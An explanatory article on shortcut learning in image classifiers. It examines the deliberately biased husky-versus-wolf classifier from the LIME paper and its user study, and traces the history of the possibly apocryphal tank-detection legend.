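# The husky-and-snow classifier and the tank-detection legend

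## What are the two stories, and what is a shortcut?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "wolf" and "husky" or "tank" and "no tank". Nobody writes the rule it uses to decide. Its builders collect pictures, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The procedure checks only whether the answers match, so a program can learn to give the right answers for a reason that has nothing to do with wolves or tanks. Teachers and writers on artificial intelligence often illustrate this with one of two stories.

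In the husky story, researchers train a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units, with connection strengths set by training) to tell dogs from wolves. The network seems to work, but it turns out to have learned to detect snow, because the wolves in the pictures stood on snow and the dogs on grass. It therefore labels a husky in a snowfield a wolf. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a long online investigation of such tales, reprints part of a 2017 article in which Evgeniy Nikolaychuk told the story much this way.

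The tank story is older. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave a full version of it in *Magical Categories* (2008). In his version, the US Army wants a network that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, then test it on another 100 photographs they had set aside, and it gets every one right. They give it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. By the time Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) repeated the story, almost everyone in the field had reportedly heard it.

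Neither story describes a documented accident. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built the husky classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?* and wrote that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to see whether people would notice the fault. Every wolf in the training pictures had snow behind it, and no husky did. The tank story has no known source. Yudkowsky said he had never found one, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes, after years of searching, that the failure probably never happened.

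### The vocabulary

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the basic terms. A classifier is a model that predicts a class, or category. A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as "tank" for a photograph of a tank. A feature is an input to the model. Strictly, a photograph's features are its pixels, but people also use the word loosely for anything in the picture that a program can pick up on, such as snow, brightness or the shape of an ear. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions, so 40 right out of 50 is 80%.

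The training set is the collection of labelled examples used to train the program. High accuracy on it proves little, since a program could score 100% by storing each picture with its answer. Builders therefore run a held-out test, which measures accuracy on examples kept out of training, usually by splitting one collection at random. The random split makes the two parts alike except for which pictures they contain, and statisticians call such parts independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." Google's glossary describes i.i.d. data as a useful construct that almost never occurs exactly in the real world.

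Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training examples, so the classifier does badly even on held-out test data. Dataset bias is a pattern that comes from how people collected the data and does not hold where the classifier will be used. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the classifier was meant to learn. In the husky pictures, snow is a shortcut for "wolf" because of dataset bias that the experimenters deliberately introduced.

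### Two hundred photographs

The tank story is easiest to check with arithmetic, whether or not it happened. Suppose we have 200 photographs, 100 with tanks, all under cloud, and 100 without tanks, all in sun. (Some tellings swap the weather, as *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) does, but this doesn't affect anything below.) We split them at random so that each half has 50 of each kind, then train on one half and hold out the other. We then collect 100 new photographs in which weather and tanks are unrelated: 25 each of tanks under cloud, tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud and empty woods in sun.

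Training could produce a program that has memorised the 100 training photographs and guesses on anything else. It could also produce one that follows the rule "cloud means tank", or one that actually finds tanks.

| What the program does | Training half | Held-out half | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls memorised answers, otherwise guesses | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Answers "tank" when it is cloudy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
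| Finds the tank | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The held-out column clearly shows which program is the memoriser, because a program that guesses has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting all 100 held-out photographs right. In Neil Fraser's early full telling of the legend (1998), the scientists lock half of their photographs in a vault because they worry that the network has merely memorised which photographs had tanks. Testing the network on the locked-away photographs rules this out.

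The held-out half cannot separate the other two programs, because its photographs came from the same outings as the training half. Every cloudy photograph in it has a tank and every sunny one has none, so "cloud means tank" and "find the tank" give the same answer on all 100. On the new photographs, the cloud rule gets only the 25 cloudy tanks and the 25 sunny woods right, so it scores 50%. It would score the same with any balance of weather, as long as half of the photographs show tanks and the same share *c* of each kind is cloudy. The rule is then right on *c* of the tanks and 1 − *c* of the rest, and ½*c* + ½(1 − *c*) is one half for any *c*.

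More photographs from the same outings would not remove the bias. Even with 200,000 of them, the tanks would all be under cloud and the woods all in sun, so the cloud rule would still score 100% on both halves. The extra pictures would help against overfitting by making memorising harder, but none would show tanks in sun or woods under cloud. A single photograph of a tank in the sun would be enough to contradict the cloud rule.

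In real data, the weather rarely matches the label perfectly. Suppose 90 of the 100 tank photographs were taken under cloud and 90 of the 100 photographs of empty woods were taken in sun. The cloud rule would then score about 90% on both the training and held-out photographs, but still 50% on the new ones. The 20 photographs that the rule gets wrong are evidence against it, but someone has to look at the errors to find that evidence.

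### The same pattern in measured results

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested something close to both halves of this example on real networks. They trained a network to tell which of three large collections of internet images (YFCC, CC and DataComp) a picture came from, a task Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011. Guessing would score 33.3%. On held-out images, the network scored 72.4% with 10,000 training images from each collection, 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. To remove the bias, they then drew three sets at random from one collection, so that nothing systematic distinguished them, and trained the network to tell them apart. With up to 1,000 images per set, it reached 100% accuracy in training but scored about 33% on held-out images.

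When there was no pattern to find, the network memorised its training data and did poorly on the held-out test. It scored well on that test when the collections did differ, and more data raised the score further. The analogy with the tank network is limited, because these networks were trained to find differences between collections and the tank network was supposed to ignore them. But the experiment shows that ordinary networks readily learn traces of how the data was collected, and that they score well on held-out tests by doing so.

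Researchers disagree about what those traces are. Liu and He found that accuracy stayed well above chance after they blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, and inferred that the network was using more than low-level quirks of the files. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing everything to one format leaves faint marks that survive blurring, noise and shrinking. Their networks could use these marks to sort even computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When they grouped the real images by content instead, the groups matched the collections at close to chance level. Their explanation also fits a result from the original study, in which 20 machine-learning researchers who played the game averaged only 45.4%. If Saleknia and Sabokrou are right, much of the "cloud"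 in this case is something people do not see.

Held-out scores can lead someone to choose the worse of two classifiers, as happened with a pair of text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. One of its clues was "Posting", a word from the message headers that appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them in the atheism group. A second version, trained after people had deleted many such clues, scored lower on held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

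### Where the terms blur

The standard account of shortcuts comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They sort decision rules by which tests they pass. An overfitting rule works on the training set but fails the held-out test. A shortcut rule also passes the held-out test, but fails on data that differ systematically from the test data. The intended rule passes all of these. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned position. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The training pictures don't establish whether shape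 or position is the right answer. People make that judgement, and Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

This is probably why the word "shortcut" is still used loosely. As of May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found no single formal definition that researchers share, and proposed its own. Shortcuts also don't always come from careless data collection. Cows mostly do stand on grass, so a program that identifies them by looking for grass is using a real regularity, but it will fail on a photo of a cow on a beach.

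The confusion that matters more for the tank story is between dataset bias and overfitting. In some versions, including one from Dennis Polis in 2012 that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects, the network fails on the first new photographs it is tested on. That is what overfitting looks like. If those photographs came from the same outings as the training set, a network that had learned the weather would have classified them correctly. The story works as a warning about dataset bias only if the network succeeds on held-out photographs and later fails on photographs from somewhere else.

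Teaching material does not always distinguish overfitting from shortcut learning. *Overfitting*, a page in Google's introductory course, defines the term as memorising the training set, but then lists a training set that does not represent real life as one of the causes. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. More examples of the same kind, or a simpler model, can cure memorising, but neither would stop a tank detector from relying on the sky in its training photos.

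### Three claims

People use the two stories to support three different claims, and the claims need different evidence.

One claim is that a classifier can learn a shortcut at all. A single real case proves this, even a contrived one. The star-and-moon network is enough, and so is the husky classifier, because its makers arranged the pictures but did not write the snow rule. The tank story supports the claim only if it happened.

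A much stronger claim is that shortcuts are common. Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, retell the tank story, grant that it may be apocryphal, and say that it still illustrates "a common pitfall in machine learning". *When more precision is worse* (2026) also calls shortcut learning common in image classification, but cites research rather than the tank story. Yudkowsky calls the problem one of the most fundamental in the field, by which he means that past success carries no statistical guarantee once the real pictures differ from the training pictures. This is easily mistaken for a claim about frequency, but it can be true even if the failure is rare. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* doubts that the problem is common, because if it were, people ought to have plenty of real failures to cite and no need for a fictional one. Establishing how common shortcuts are takes a count, or at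 least many documented cases, rather than one story or a classifier deliberately built to fail.

The remaining claim is that shortcuts go unnoticed until someone uses the classifier. This is partly because a held-out test from the same collection will not reveal a shortcut that runs through the whole collection. But the claim also depends on whether people would notice the shortcut themselves. In Fraser's telling, nobody could work out for a long time why the network had failed. Ribeiro and colleagues say that faults of this kind can be very hard to spot from the raw data and the predictions alone. Yet anyone who sorted the 200 photographs into two piles, tanks and empty woods, would have a fair chance of noticing the difference in weather.

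## What did the husky experiment do and find?

The husky experiment takes up a short section near the end of *Why Should I Trust You?*, a paper about LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions of any classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a fault into their wolf detector to test whether more people would notice it with LIME's help than without. The popular story describes the classifier but leaves out this test of people, which was the purpose of the experiment.

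### The classifier

The training set was tiny: 20 photographs, which the experimenters picked by hand so that snow lay behind every wolf and behind no husky. They did not train a neural network on these pictures. They took Inception, an image-recognition network that Google had already trained, ran each photograph through its opening layers and recorded the numbers that came out of the first max-pooling layer. (A max-pooling layer slides a small window across a grid of numbers and keeps the largest number in each window, which shrinks the grid.) These numbers then served as inputs to a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

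P(wolf) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), where *t* = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

The *h*s are the numbers from Inception. Training set only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and did not change Google's Inception network.

On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this pattern but give no accuracy for the 60 photographs and no count of exceptions, and they do not say how many showed a wolf without snow or a husky with it. Their remark about light backgrounds suggests that "snow detector" is not quite accurate, since pale sand or concrete might have led to the same prediction.

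The choice of layer matters a great deal. In the Inception design that the paper cites, the first max-pooling layer outputs a 56 by 56 grid with 64 numbers at each point, or about 200,000 numbers. Each number depends on a patch only 11 pixels across, in a picture 224 pixels wide. A patch that small can hold an edge, a colour or a bit of texture, but hardly an ear or a muzzle. Inception's later layers combine these fragments into larger shapes, but the experimenters left those layers out. Logistic regression cannot replace them because it only adds up weighted inputs. It can easily learn that pale, smooth patches near the bottom edge count towards "wolf", but it has no good way to learn to recognise a wolf's face wherever it is in the picture.

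The classifier also had about 10,000 inputs for every training photograph, so a huge number of weightings would have fitted all 20 labels perfectly. Standard software for logistic regression penalises large weights by default, which favours a cue that shifts thousands of inputs slightly over one that shifts a few inputs a lot. A snowfield covers far more of a photograph than a pair of eyes does, so if the experimenters used such a penalty, the classifier was almost certain to rely on the snow.

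The husky classifier doesn't show what a deep network learns from ordinary photographs, because nobody trained a deep network on these pictures and the pictures were not ordinary. The same paper also examines the complete Inception network's predictions for a photograph that includes an acoustic guitar. The top predictions were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). LIME traced the wrong top prediction to the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar, and Ribeiro and colleagues thought the evidence for each prediction was "quite natural to humans". This was the paper's only example from an image network trained in the normal way, and it did not reveal a shortcut, though one photograph is weak evidence.

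Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, ran the husky photograph that the paper made famous through the complete, unmodified Inception v3, a later version of the network. Despite the snow in the picture, it predicted "Eskimo dog", another name for a husky, with 83% probability.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It feeds in altered copies of one input and watches how the output changes. *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016 that introduces the method, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as its example. Delete words at random, run the classifier on what is left, and it soon becomes clear that "hate" was doing the work. Photographs have no words to delete, so LIME works with patches:

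1. Cut the photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring and similar pixels. Describe any version of the photograph by a row of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each superpixel still visible and a 0 for each one greyed out. The original is all 1s.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. The number greyed out is random too.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its probability for the class in question, such as "wolf".
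4. Give every copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original photograph.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the 1s and 0s, using only a few of the superpixels. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The copies have to be random because there can be too many possible versions to try them all. Sokol and Flach's software cut the husky photograph into 11 superpixels, which gives 2,048 possible versions. With 72 superpixels, there are more than 10²¹.

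Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim as a single formula:

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*) ]

Here *x* is the photograph, *f* is the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and *G* is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, in this case linear models. *L* measures how badly a model *g* approximates the classifier near this photograph, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The explanation ξ(*x*) is the *g* that minimizes *L* + Ω.

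For *L* they use a weighted squared loss, added up over all the altered copies:

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each copy appears here as a picture, *z*, which goes into the classifier, and as a row of 1s and 0s, *z*′, which goes into the simple model. The bracket is the gap between the two outputs. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where *D* is a distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A large gap on a nearly intact copy therefore counts much more than an equally large gap on a mostly grey one. The "local" in LIME's full name, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, refers to this weighting.

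The cruder term, Ω, is zero if *g* uses at most *K* superpixels and infinite otherwise. Finding the best set of *K* superpixels exactly is intractable, so LIME first picks *K* of them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. For the guitar photograph, *K* was 10. Explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes in 2016, nearly all of it spent running the network on altered copies of the image.

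The fit can be done by hand for a toy photograph of a husky with only three superpixels: snow, the dog's head and the sky. Each patch is either kept or greyed, which gives eight versions, so the fit can use all of them. Let *D*² be the number of greyed patches, and let σ² = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, so that the weight halves with each additional grey patch. Suppose the classifier gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

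| Snow | Head | Sky | Classifier's P(wolf) | Weight | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1/2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 1/2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 1/4 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 1/4 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 1/8 | 0.08 |

The linear model has one coefficient per patch, plus a constant that the paper's formula omits but regression software normally includes. The table holds every combination of visible and grey patches, and each greyed patch halves the weight regardless of the others. The best coefficient for a patch is therefore the weighted average probability with the patch visible, minus the weighted average with it grey.

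With the snow visible, that average is (1 × 0.90 + ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.75 + ¼ × 0.75) divided by (1 + ½ + ½ + ¼), or 1.9125/2.25 = 0.85. With the snow grey it is 0.15, so the coefficient for snow is 0.70. For the sky the averages are 0.65 and 0.55, which gives 0.10. For the head both averages are about 0.62, so its coefficient is zero. The constant comes to 0.083, and the finished explanation is

P(wolf) ≈ 0.083 + 0.70 × snow + 0 × head + 0.10 × sky.

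A heatmap of these numbers would show the snow brightly, the sky faintly and the dog as dark. If *K* were 1, only the snow would remain, still with a coefficient of 0.70.

The last column of the table shows how closely the linear model imitates the classifier. The linear model is off by about 0.02 on the untouched photograph and about 0.07 on the all-grey version. It can't be perfect, because in this made-up classifier the sky matters only when the snow is visible, and a sum of separate contributions can't represent that. The weights determine how the error is spread across the versions. The zero for the head applies only to this photograph, and a different husky picture would need its own eight runs.

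How far such numbers can be trusted depends partly on how well LIME performs when the right explanation is known. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on book and DVD reviews, using classifiers limited to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. The researchers ran no equivalent count for images. The husky classifier comes closest, because they knew the explanation should highlight snow, and the heatmap they printed does highlight it.

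### The user study

The participants were 27 people with some training in machine learning, because the task required familiarity with the idea that a correlation in the data may not hold elsewhere. The published paper describes them as graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in the subject. The first version, a preprint from February 2016, describes them as "graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications". The classifier, photographs and results are the same in both versions, so these are presumably the same 27 people with a corrected description, though how expert they were is somewhat uncertain. The published paper also adds a passage on LIME's limits, with the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Greying out patches could not explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

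Each participant first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, without explanations, for a balanced set of wolves and huskies. Eight were right. The other two were a wolf that was not on snow, which the classifier had called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it had called a wolf. The participants then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Afterward, they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

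Three evaluators independently read each participant's written reasoning and judged whether it mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using. The experiment used the majority judgment.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

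The paper reports only these totals, not who changed their mind, but some conclusions follow from them. Before the explanations, 17 people distrusted the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow, so at least five had some other reason for distrusting it. Eight correct predictions out of ten is not impressive when a coin toss would get about five, and ten predictions are few to judge by. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the small number of examples had kept initial trust low. After the explanations, 25 of the 27 people mentioned snow and three trusted the classifier, so at least one person mentioned snow and still trusted it.

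The totals also limit how easily chance could explain the changes. Suppose the second round had no real effect, and people who changed their answers were equally likely to do so in either direction. For snow, the totals allow anything from 13 people starting to mention it and none stopping, to 15 starting and two stopping. Splits at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tries and once in 400, respectively. For trust, the totals allow anything from seven people losing it and none gaining it, to ten losing it and three gaining it. Splits at least that lopsided would occur by chance between 2% and 9% of the time. The rise in mentions of snow is therefore solid even with 27 people, but the fall in trust is less certain.

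### How much the design can bear

A bigger concern than luck is that the study had no control group. Everyone saw the ten photographs twice, with the explanations added the second time. Even without explanations, someone who has just guessed how an algorithm works and is then shown the same pictures and asked the same question will probably look harder, and may also suspect that the first guess was wrong.

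Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) included the missing comparison in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They rebuilt the husky task with 242 participants from an online work platform and assigned each to a single group. One group got no explanations. Another got maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without using the classifier, in case any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. Colin and colleagues call this control critical and list the original husky study among the earlier work that lacked it.

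Their group without explanations gives a rough idea of how much further looking helps. Participants predicted the classifier's output on new photographs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 55.7% of the time after one round of examples and 62.9% after three. The task was different and each round brought new pictures, so these figures do not apply directly to the original study, but they make it hard to believe that a second look alone raised the mentions of snow there from 12 to 25. The heatmaps very likely caused most of the increase, though their exact share is unknown.

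The trust result is also limited because the experiment used only one classifier, and it was bad. People were right to trust it less, but a heatmap might make people more wary of any classifier, including a good one. The husky results alone therefore don't show whether LIME made people more discerning or just more suspicious. The paper's newsgroup experiments did ask people to choose between a better and a worse classifier, but they used text and different participants.

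The shortcut was also very easy to see. If the balanced set had five animals of each kind, as it presumably did, the classifier called all five photographs with snow "wolf" and all five without snow "husky". Snow is easy to name, covers a large area, and falls neatly into superpixels. The traces left by image resizing, which may explain some of the results on telling image collections apart, have none of these properties.

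It is less clear how to interpret the 12 participants (44%) who suspected snow after seeing ten pictures without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such faults were hard to spot that way, and this result counts against the strongest version of the claim that shortcuts go unnoticed. But the experimenters had chosen the pictures to include a wolf without snow and a husky on snow, and the classifier's errors on those two pictures were the evidence that it detected snow rather than wolves. A held-out test from the same biased collection would contain no such pictures, so someone looking at its results would have little reason to consider the background. The participants also knew they were judging an algorithm. The share who suspected snow would probably be lower among people with no reason to be suspicious.

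Scoring the answers also took some judgement. "Background" counted as much as "snow", and a participant who listed snow among several guesses counted as much as one who was sure of it. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people were much more certain afterwards, but they don't give figures for certainty, how often the three evaluators agreed, or whether they knew which answers came from the second round. None of this seems likely to explain the jump from 12 to 25, though it could have lowered the 12.

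The study is decent evidence that most people who know some machine learning will work out a classifier's glaring shortcut when they see heatmaps of its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues granted that the sample was small but concluded that the experiment "demonstrates the utility of explaining individual predictions". That seems fair for this one easy case. Conclusions about subtler faults, or about people without machine learning training, would need another study.

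### Attempts to repeat it

The closest attempt to rebuild the classifier and its explanations is a bachelor's thesis from Utrecht University, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (Van Busschbach, 2023). Van Busschbach did not have the original photographs, and the original paper gives no parameters for the logistic regression or the linear fit. The thesis uses new pictures from Google Images, with ten wolves on snow and ten huskies off snow for training, and five more of each for testing. It does not include a user study.

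Van Busschbach's thesis also leaves out Inception, training the logistic regression directly on the red, green and blue values of pictures shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. This classifier got seven of the ten test pictures right. Those pictures had the same bias as the training set, so a rule that accurately tracked the snow would have got all ten right, while coin-flipping would get seven or more right about one time in six. The classifier therefore learned the snow shortcut weakly at best, which makes the thesis a poor test of how readily the original classifier would have learned it.

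For the explanations, van Busschbach picked three photographs and made 5,000 altered copies of each. For a wolf on snow, and for a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf, LIME highlighted mostly snowy patches. It also highlighted the wolf's brown leg. Most of the wolf pictures had part of the animal in about that spot, and all the wolves were brown, so the classifier may have learned a second, unplanned shortcut. With 20 hand-picked pictures, it is hard to control for everything except snow.

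The explanation for the husky off the snow was blank because every superpixel had a coefficient of zero. Van Busschbach traced this to the way LIME alters pictures. The classifier predicted "husky" whenever there was no white at the bottom, and greying out patches never adds white, so all 5,000 altered copies were classified as "husky" and the linear model had no variation to fit. Recording probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers would probably have produced some small coefficients. LIME would still have difficulty, because it works by removing parts of the picture, and the evidence for "husky" here was the absence of white. The original study must have had the same problem, since about half of the ten predictions that participants saw were "husky". The only heatmap in the paper is for a "wolf" prediction.

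Van Busschbach also found that the explanations were unstable. They changed with the random seed, the number of altered copies and the fill colour (grey or black), although snow remained visible as the main influence throughout. The
 method may have caused some of this instability. The thesis describes using the distance between a copy and the original directly as the copy's weight, without the exponential formula that turns distance into closeness. If that description is accurate, the copies least like the photograph got the most weight, whereas LIME is supposed to give them the least.

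Sokol and Flach also object to the original result because of fill colour. The LIME software they describe fills each hidden superpixel with that patch's own average colour, rather than a fixed grey. The average colour of snow is off-white, so "hidden" snow still looks like snow, and they argue that this casts doubt on the importance of snow in the husky photograph. In their own test on that photograph, switching to black fill reversed the order of the two most influential patches. When they hid everything except the most influential one, "Eskimo dog" was at 77% with average-colour fill and 9% with black fill.

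The fill colour clearly matters, but this flaw seems more likely to make LIME miss a snow rule than report a false one. If hiding the snow barely changes the picture, it will barely change the classifier's output, and the snow will get a coefficient near zero. In the husky experiment, LIME did find a snow rule. Sokol and Flach also tested the complete Inception v3 rather than the logistic regression, so what mattered to their network need not have mattered to the original classifier. The best evidence that the original classifier relied on snow comes from how the experimenters chose the 20 training photographs and what the classifier did with the other 60, rather than from LIME.

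Later researchers have copied the study with people more often than the classifier. Colin and colleagues used the first version of Inception, as the original had, and biased it with a similar set of wolf and husky pictures. They chose test pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which stopped participants from scoring well just by recognising the animal. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reused the scenario with 84 participants, and *VisionLogic* (2025) with 161, to compare newer explanation methods. All three studies measured whether people could predict what the classifier would do. Colin and colleagues chose not to ask about trust, because liking an explanation doesn't prove that someone understands the classifier. The rise in people who work out the rule can therefore be compared with later studies, but the only evidence for the fall in trust from 10 people to 3 is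 still the original study of 27 people.

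## Did the tank failure ever happen?

Nobody has produced a report of the tank failure or identified a date, laboratory or participant. People who looked for evidence started with recent tellings of the story and traced the citations back to versions from the early 1990s, which cite no source.

### Back to 1992

Yudkowsky's 2008 version has the same 200 photographs and failed Pentagon test as a web essay by Fraser (1998). Fraser sets the story in the 1980s and says the network was part of a plan to equip every tank with a camera and a computer that would warn its crew of enemies hiding nearby. He cites no source and comments that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter".

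Other writers clearly copied Fraser. A 2003 computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur has the same 200 photographs and nearly the same closing joke, in which the government is the "proud owner" of an expensive device for telling sunny days from cloudy ones. Null and Lobur leave out Fraser's doubt and present the project as a real US military project. *The Future of Neural Networks* reuses whole sentences of Fraser's but puts the tanks in sunny photographs instead of cloudy ones. So a version that contradicts another on a central detail can still be a copy of it. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, has collected more than twenty tellings, but they are not all independent.

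In September 1994, four years before Fraser's essay, Fernando Pereira told the story on RISKS, an online digest about the dangers of computers. In his version, a defence contractor's network finds even well-hidden tanks, then fails on new images from the client. The pictures with tanks turn out to have a different average brightness from the rest. Pereira asked whether this had actually happened or was just "urban folklore", and Branwen's collection contains no answer.

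That April, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues had told the story in a paper on chemical analysis, crediting the BBC programme *Horizon*. They may have misremembered the programme's title. Branwen found a similar story in a different series, *The Machine That Changed the World*, in an episode that the BBC broadcast on 8 November 1991, and infers that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was telling it by then. The Boston station WGBH made the series with the BBC, according to Foro Histórico's *The Machine That Changed the World*. TheTVDB's *The Thinking Machine* (2010) dates the episode's American broadcast to 27 April 1992, so people in both countries could have heard the story on television.

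The earliest known printed version is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, and Stuart Dreyfus. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, presumably around 1960, and call it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). The army photographs some woods without tanks, then the same woods with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network succeeds on pictures from both sets that were held out of training, but fails on new pictures of the same woods. Eventually someone notices that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

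While searching for the story's source, Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus also told it in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a book published in 1992, the same year as the article. The wording is almost the same, but Dreyfus introduces the story in the book as "one of connectionism's first applications", without the words "legend of". Someone who read it there would have thought it really happened. It isn't clear which text Dreyfus wrote first, so he may have added "legend" to the article rather than removed it from the book.

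The book is a revision of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and Branwen reports that the tank story is not in the older edition. This is some evidence that Dreyfus had not heard the story by then, since he would have had good reason to print it, but the evidence is weak because neural networks were not the main target of the 1972 book.

The only evidence that the story existed before 1991 is people's memories of hearing it. Chris Brew said in 2017 that he had heard a version in 1984 with pigeons instead of a neural network. An anonymous reader told Branwen that a lecturer on a master's course had described the tank failure in 1990. If either memory is right, the story was spreading by word of mouth before it reached television.

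### How the versions conflict

The table lists some of these versions alongside others from Branwen's collection: Andrew Ilachinski's book on cellular automata, lecture notes from Rice University, an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, Gordon Rugg's statistics textbook, Blay Whitby's beginner's guide to artificial intelligence, a blog post by Alexander Harrowell, and an interview with Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory.

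| Year | Teller | Whose project, and when | What set the pictures apart | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Dreyfus and Dreyfus | US Army, early days of the perceptron | Tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud; the network learned shadows | The researchers took more pictures of the same woods |
| 1994 | Pereira | US defence contractor, no date | Different average brightness | The client supplied new images |
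| 1998 | Fraser | Pentagon, 1980s | Tanks under cloud, empty woods in sun | The Pentagon commissioned new photographs |
| 2001 | Ilachinski | US Army, "recently" | Tanks under heavy cloud or in shadow; the network learned the time of day | It failed on images from outside the training set |
| 2002 | Rice lecture | US military, 1991 Gulf War | Friendly tanks under blue sky, enemy tanks in fuzzy spy photos | Real tanks in a test fired at nothing or at everything |
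| 2006 | Hayles | "The army", no date | Real tanks and plywood ones, filmed on different days, one of them overcast | It failed when both kinds stood in one landscape |
| 2007 | Rugg | NATO researchers, no date | NATO tanks in Arizona sun, Warsaw Pact tanks on grey winter steppes | A demonstration to the military went wrong |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | US Army, no date | Tanks under cloud, empty forest in sun | The Pentagon ran its own tests |
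| 2011 | Minsky | A US research institution, no date | Film developed differently, so one set was darker | Someone found out a few hours later |
| 2012 | Whitby | A research team, no date | Tanks in the morning, empty range after lunch; the network learned the angle of shadows | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |
| 2017 | Harrowell | 1980s, Soviet tanks in reconnaissance photographs | The Red Army usually trained in good weather | "Someone noticed" |

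Dates rule out a few of these as origins. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a legend from the days of the perceptron only a year after the Gulf War, so it can't have come from a failure in that war. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong suggested that the story grew out of a collection of tank images made at Fort Carson, but Kaufman ruled this out because the report on that collection dates from November 1993.

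Later writers probably copied the weather in the tank story from Fraser. In Branwen's collection, every version from before 1998 that mentions the weather puts the tanks in the sun. Fraser puts them under cloud, and so do most later versions that compare tanks with empty scenery. Fraser, or whoever told him the story, probably swapped the sun and cloud.

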